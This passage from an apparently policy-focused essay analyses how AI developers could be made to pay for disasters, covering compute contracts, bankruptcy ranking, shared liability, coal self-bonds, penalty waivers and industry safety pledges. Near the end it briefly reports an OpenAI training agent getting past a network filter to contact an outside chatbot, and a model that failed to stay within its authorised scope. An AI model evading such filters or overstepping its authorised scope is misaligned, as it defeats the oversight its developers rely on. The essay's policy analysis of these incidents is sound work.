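Market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect. Trout notes that a young AI company's assets are mostly software, ideas and staff. Software and ideas can lose much of their value when a company defaults, and California does not enforce contracts that stop staff from joining a rival. A disaster would also depress the share price just when the company needed to sell shares to pay for it. OpenAI reportedly wants investors to value it at $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but investors might value it much lower soon after an accident.

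### Computing commitments

Anthropic has also promised much of its future money to suppliers. Its draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion of spending on computing over a decade, about 80 percent of it either non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report published by CNA, gives the main items, which total about $414 billion: $161.2 billion for equipment leases related to Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic may spend a further $84.5 billion with xAI, most of which it can cancel at 90 days' notice.

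NDTV Profit reported that the total had reached $900.9 billion by November, but it does not give the non-cancellable part. Some of the increase may come from a different way of counting. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against comparing the September figure directly with a later estimate that includes optional spending.

Anthropic needs to grow quickly to meet these bills. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. At the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year. The company therefore could not pay victims from its cash without consequences.

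In an American bankruptcy, people with claims for damages usually rank equally with ordinary suppliers and behind lenders who hold collateral. Suppose a developer fails with $300 billion of assets, owing $500 billion to victims and $400 billion to suppliers of computing capacity. Everyone receives a third of what they are owed, so the victims get $167 billion. Without the supply contracts, they would have received all $300 billion. The suppliers might claim less if they could sell the capacity to others, though that would be difficult if the disaster had also reduced demand for AI. A properly designed trust, funded before the accident, would keep the victims' money out of the suppliers' reach.

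### Shared residual liability

Friedman would make other developers pay what the developer responsible could not. He bases this on the insurance guaranty associations in American states. When an insurer becomes insolvent, the association pays its customers' claims, usually up to a limit, and charges the surviving insurers. Each surviving AI developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses similar formulas to charge banks.

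Suppose five developers are each worth $500 billion and one of them does $1,100 billion of damage. It pays $500 billion and fails, which leaves $600 billion unpaid. If the formula gives the other four shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they pay $240 billion, $180 billion, $120 billion and $60 billion. A disaster costing $5,000 billion would bankrupt all five, and the victims would receive $2,500 billion, which is half of the damage, compared with a tenth if only the responsible developer paid.

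If one developer has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing the $5,000 billion disaster, the scheme costs that developer and each of its rivals an average of $0.5 billion a year. Each rival therefore has as much financial reason to prevent the disaster as the developer does.

Friedman expects the developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits. They might also share tools for detecting and restraining dangerous behaviour in models. A developer now has little reason to pay for such tools alone, because its rivals can copy them, but with shared liability it would benefit when rivals used them. The developers could also insure one another, as many of the largest American law firms do despite competing for clients. Friedman would add an exemption from competition law to remove any doubt that the developers could legally cooperate in these ways.

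The scheme could create moral hazard, since a developer might take less care if its rivals would pay for some of the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is to charge the rivals only after the responsible developer has run out of money, so that its owners lose as much as they would without the scheme. He also argues that any remaining recklessness would give the rivals more reason to watch one another, whereas at present the public bears the cost.

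But Friedman doubts that developers should always have to go bankrupt first. A failing company might be close to an important safety discovery, or less careful owners might buy its technology. He suggests that the rivals' payments could instead begin when damage reaches a fixed amount or when an official decides, and that the responsible developer might have to repay them as a loan. An exception for valuable companies could easily end up covering every large developer, because each could claim that its research was vital to safety.

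The suggested formula would also base each developer's share of the bill on its computing power, models and revenue, which reflect its size more than how careful it is. A developer that doubled its spending on monitoring would therefore owe the same share. The regulator could add audit results to the formula, but would then need a reliable way to score them. Developers also could not stop a rival's dangerous release unless the law or an agreement gave them that power. If a reckless developer refused to sign a safety agreement and then caused a disaster, the careful ones would still have to pay for it.

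Guaranty associations work best when one insurer fails and the rest stay healthy. They usually limit what they charge each insurer per year, so that one failure does not cause others. An AI disaster might cut the value of every developer at once. If the four rivals lost 60 percent of their value, they would have $800 billion to contribute instead of $2,000 billion. A yearly limit would help them survive, but victims would wait longer for their money. Friedman also accepts that the scheme would do little if courts rarely held the first developer liable, because there would be no unpaid damages to share.

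### Coal companies' promises to pay

American coal mining is a precedent for regulators accepting a company's promise without collateral. A 1977 federal law requires mining companies to guarantee that they will restore the land. Many buy a bond from an insurer, but states could also accept a "self-bond", which was the company's own promise to pay. To qualify, the company had to pass a financial test, for example by having a credit rating of A or better or low debts relative to its net worth.

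Three of the largest producers then went bankrupt: Alpha Natural Resources in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Wyoming had told Alpha in May 2015 that it no longer passed the test and had 90 days to replace $411 million of self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy without replacing them. The state settled for a priority claim to $61 million, about 15 percent of the amount, and made a similar deal with Arch for $75 million out of $486 million.

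Wyoming had reason not to insist on full payment, because closing the mines would have eliminated jobs, reduced tax revenue and left the state to restore the land. The mines kept operating, and the producers or their successors later replaced the self-bonds with outside guarantees, so the public avoided the worst outcome. But the self-bonds had offered little protection when the state needed it, because by the time a company failed the test, it could not easily find anyone else to guarantee its debts.

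A regulator would probably get even less warning before an AI developer became insolvent. Coal prices fell over several years, and engineers could estimate the cost of restoring a mine, whereas a developer might go from healthy to insolvent in a day. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, so the company would not qualify for a self-bond on its credit rating. A ceiling backed by cash or an outside guarantee from the start would not depend on such a test.

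### How waivers weaken a ceiling

When the Federal Reserve reserved the right to suspend penalties in a crisis, it asked whether the possibility of a waiver might weaken banks' incentive to declare an honest ceiling. It also asked whether regulators should be able to waive a penalty that would threaten a bank's survival. A bank that expected such a waiver would have little to fear from the largest penalties.

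Let w be the chance that the regulator waives the fine after a breach. The firm then expects to pay only 1 − w of it, so it chooses a ceiling where

P(L > C) = k / (r × (1 − w))

Take a developer with a cost of capital of 10 percent, a penalty rate of 10 and a 1 percent yearly chance of doing more than $2 billion of damage. As before, the chance falls to a quarter each time the amount doubles:

| Chance of a waiver | Chance of a breach the developer accepts | Ceiling it declares |
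|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | $2.0 billion |
| 50% | 2% | $1.4 billion |
| 75% | 4% | $1.0 billion |
| 90% | 10% | $0.6 billion |

The regulator could offset random waivers by raising the rate. With a 50 percent chance of a waiver, a rate of 20 would bring the ceiling back to $2 billion. But a government is more likely to waive an enormous fine than a small one. Suppose the developer expects to pay no fine if the damage passes $10 billion, because the fine would ruin it. Its best ceiling is then $1.96 billion instead of $2 billion, a change the regulator would hardly notice. But the developer would owe about $70 billion at $9 billion of damage and nothing at $11 billion. It would lose its main reason to prevent the worst accidents, and might even gain by letting the damage from a bad one grow past $10 billion.

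An exception for national emergencies would be harder to justify for AI developers than for banks. A market crash can cause heavy losses at a bank that did nothing to bring it about, and a waiver lets that bank keep operating. But a developer's own model might cause the emergency, and the exception would then waive the penalty for the harm it was meant to deter.

The government would also face pressure to be lenient. Anthropic warns that some of its computing suppliers depend on outside financing to buy chips and build capacity, so the failure of such a large customer could hurt them and their lenders. Common Dreams predicts that once pension and index funds own shares in AI developers, millions of households will have a reason to oppose slowing those developers down. A huge fine would also cost these households money. Smaller developers would have fewer defenders, so the same legal penalty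 might be much more likely to be enforced against them.

Collecting the fine in shares would make a waiver less likely. If a developer worth $500 billion owed $300 billion, it could issue enough new shares to give a compensation fund 60 percent of the company. It would keep its cash and continue operating, while the existing owners would lose the $300 billion. The shares would not help after a disaster that left the company worthless. And if the government controlled the fund, it would become the main owner of a company it was supposed to discipline.

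### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's pauses

The developers' own promises are some evidence of how they behave when nobody can fine them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. On Thezvi's similar reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

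Anthropic's argument about competitors was reasonable, but a limit that depends on their actions offers little protection in a close race. Anthropic also paid nothing for withdrawing its promise, whereas a bank using the pre-commitment approach could not have changed its figure until the end of the period.

OpenAI's behaviour in August and September 2026 is more encouraging. On August 18 it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. On September 20 an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved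 the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions delayed OpenAI's work in a very competitive market, which is evidence that developers will sometimes give something up for safety. But OpenAI acted after specific failures and decided for itself when to resume. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, sixteen days after announcing the two-week pause. A company that stops to fix a fault it has just found might still abandon a limit it set a year earlier, especially if nothing has gone wrong yet.

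Common Dreams argues that non-cancellable computing contracts give developers a powerful incentive not to pause. Anthropic has $414 billion of such commitments, or nearly $3.5 billion a month if paid evenly over ten years. A pause in training could cost much less than that, because Anthropic could use some of the idle capacity to sell more of its existing models. Tom's Hardware reports that customer demand has exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity, and that serving customers accounted for less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026. The cost of withdrawing a popular model would be harder to offset.

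### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Common Dreams, which gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", argues that such self-regulation amounts to no regulation.

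That is a little too harsh, because an independent auditor with good access might notice a breach that the developer had missed or hidden. Publicly promising to follow the accord may also carry some legal risk, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue a listed company over false statements. But these rules cover misleading people, not doing too much harm, and a signatory that openly changed its policy might not break either of them.

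The accord sets no maximum amount of harm and no penalty for exceeding one, so it is not a risk ceiling. The signatories could add both by contract, without waiting for Congress. Each could declare a ceiling and place $2 billion with an independent trustee, who would have to pay the money into a victims' fund if the auditor found a breach. The developer would then lose the money even if the government preferred to be lenient.
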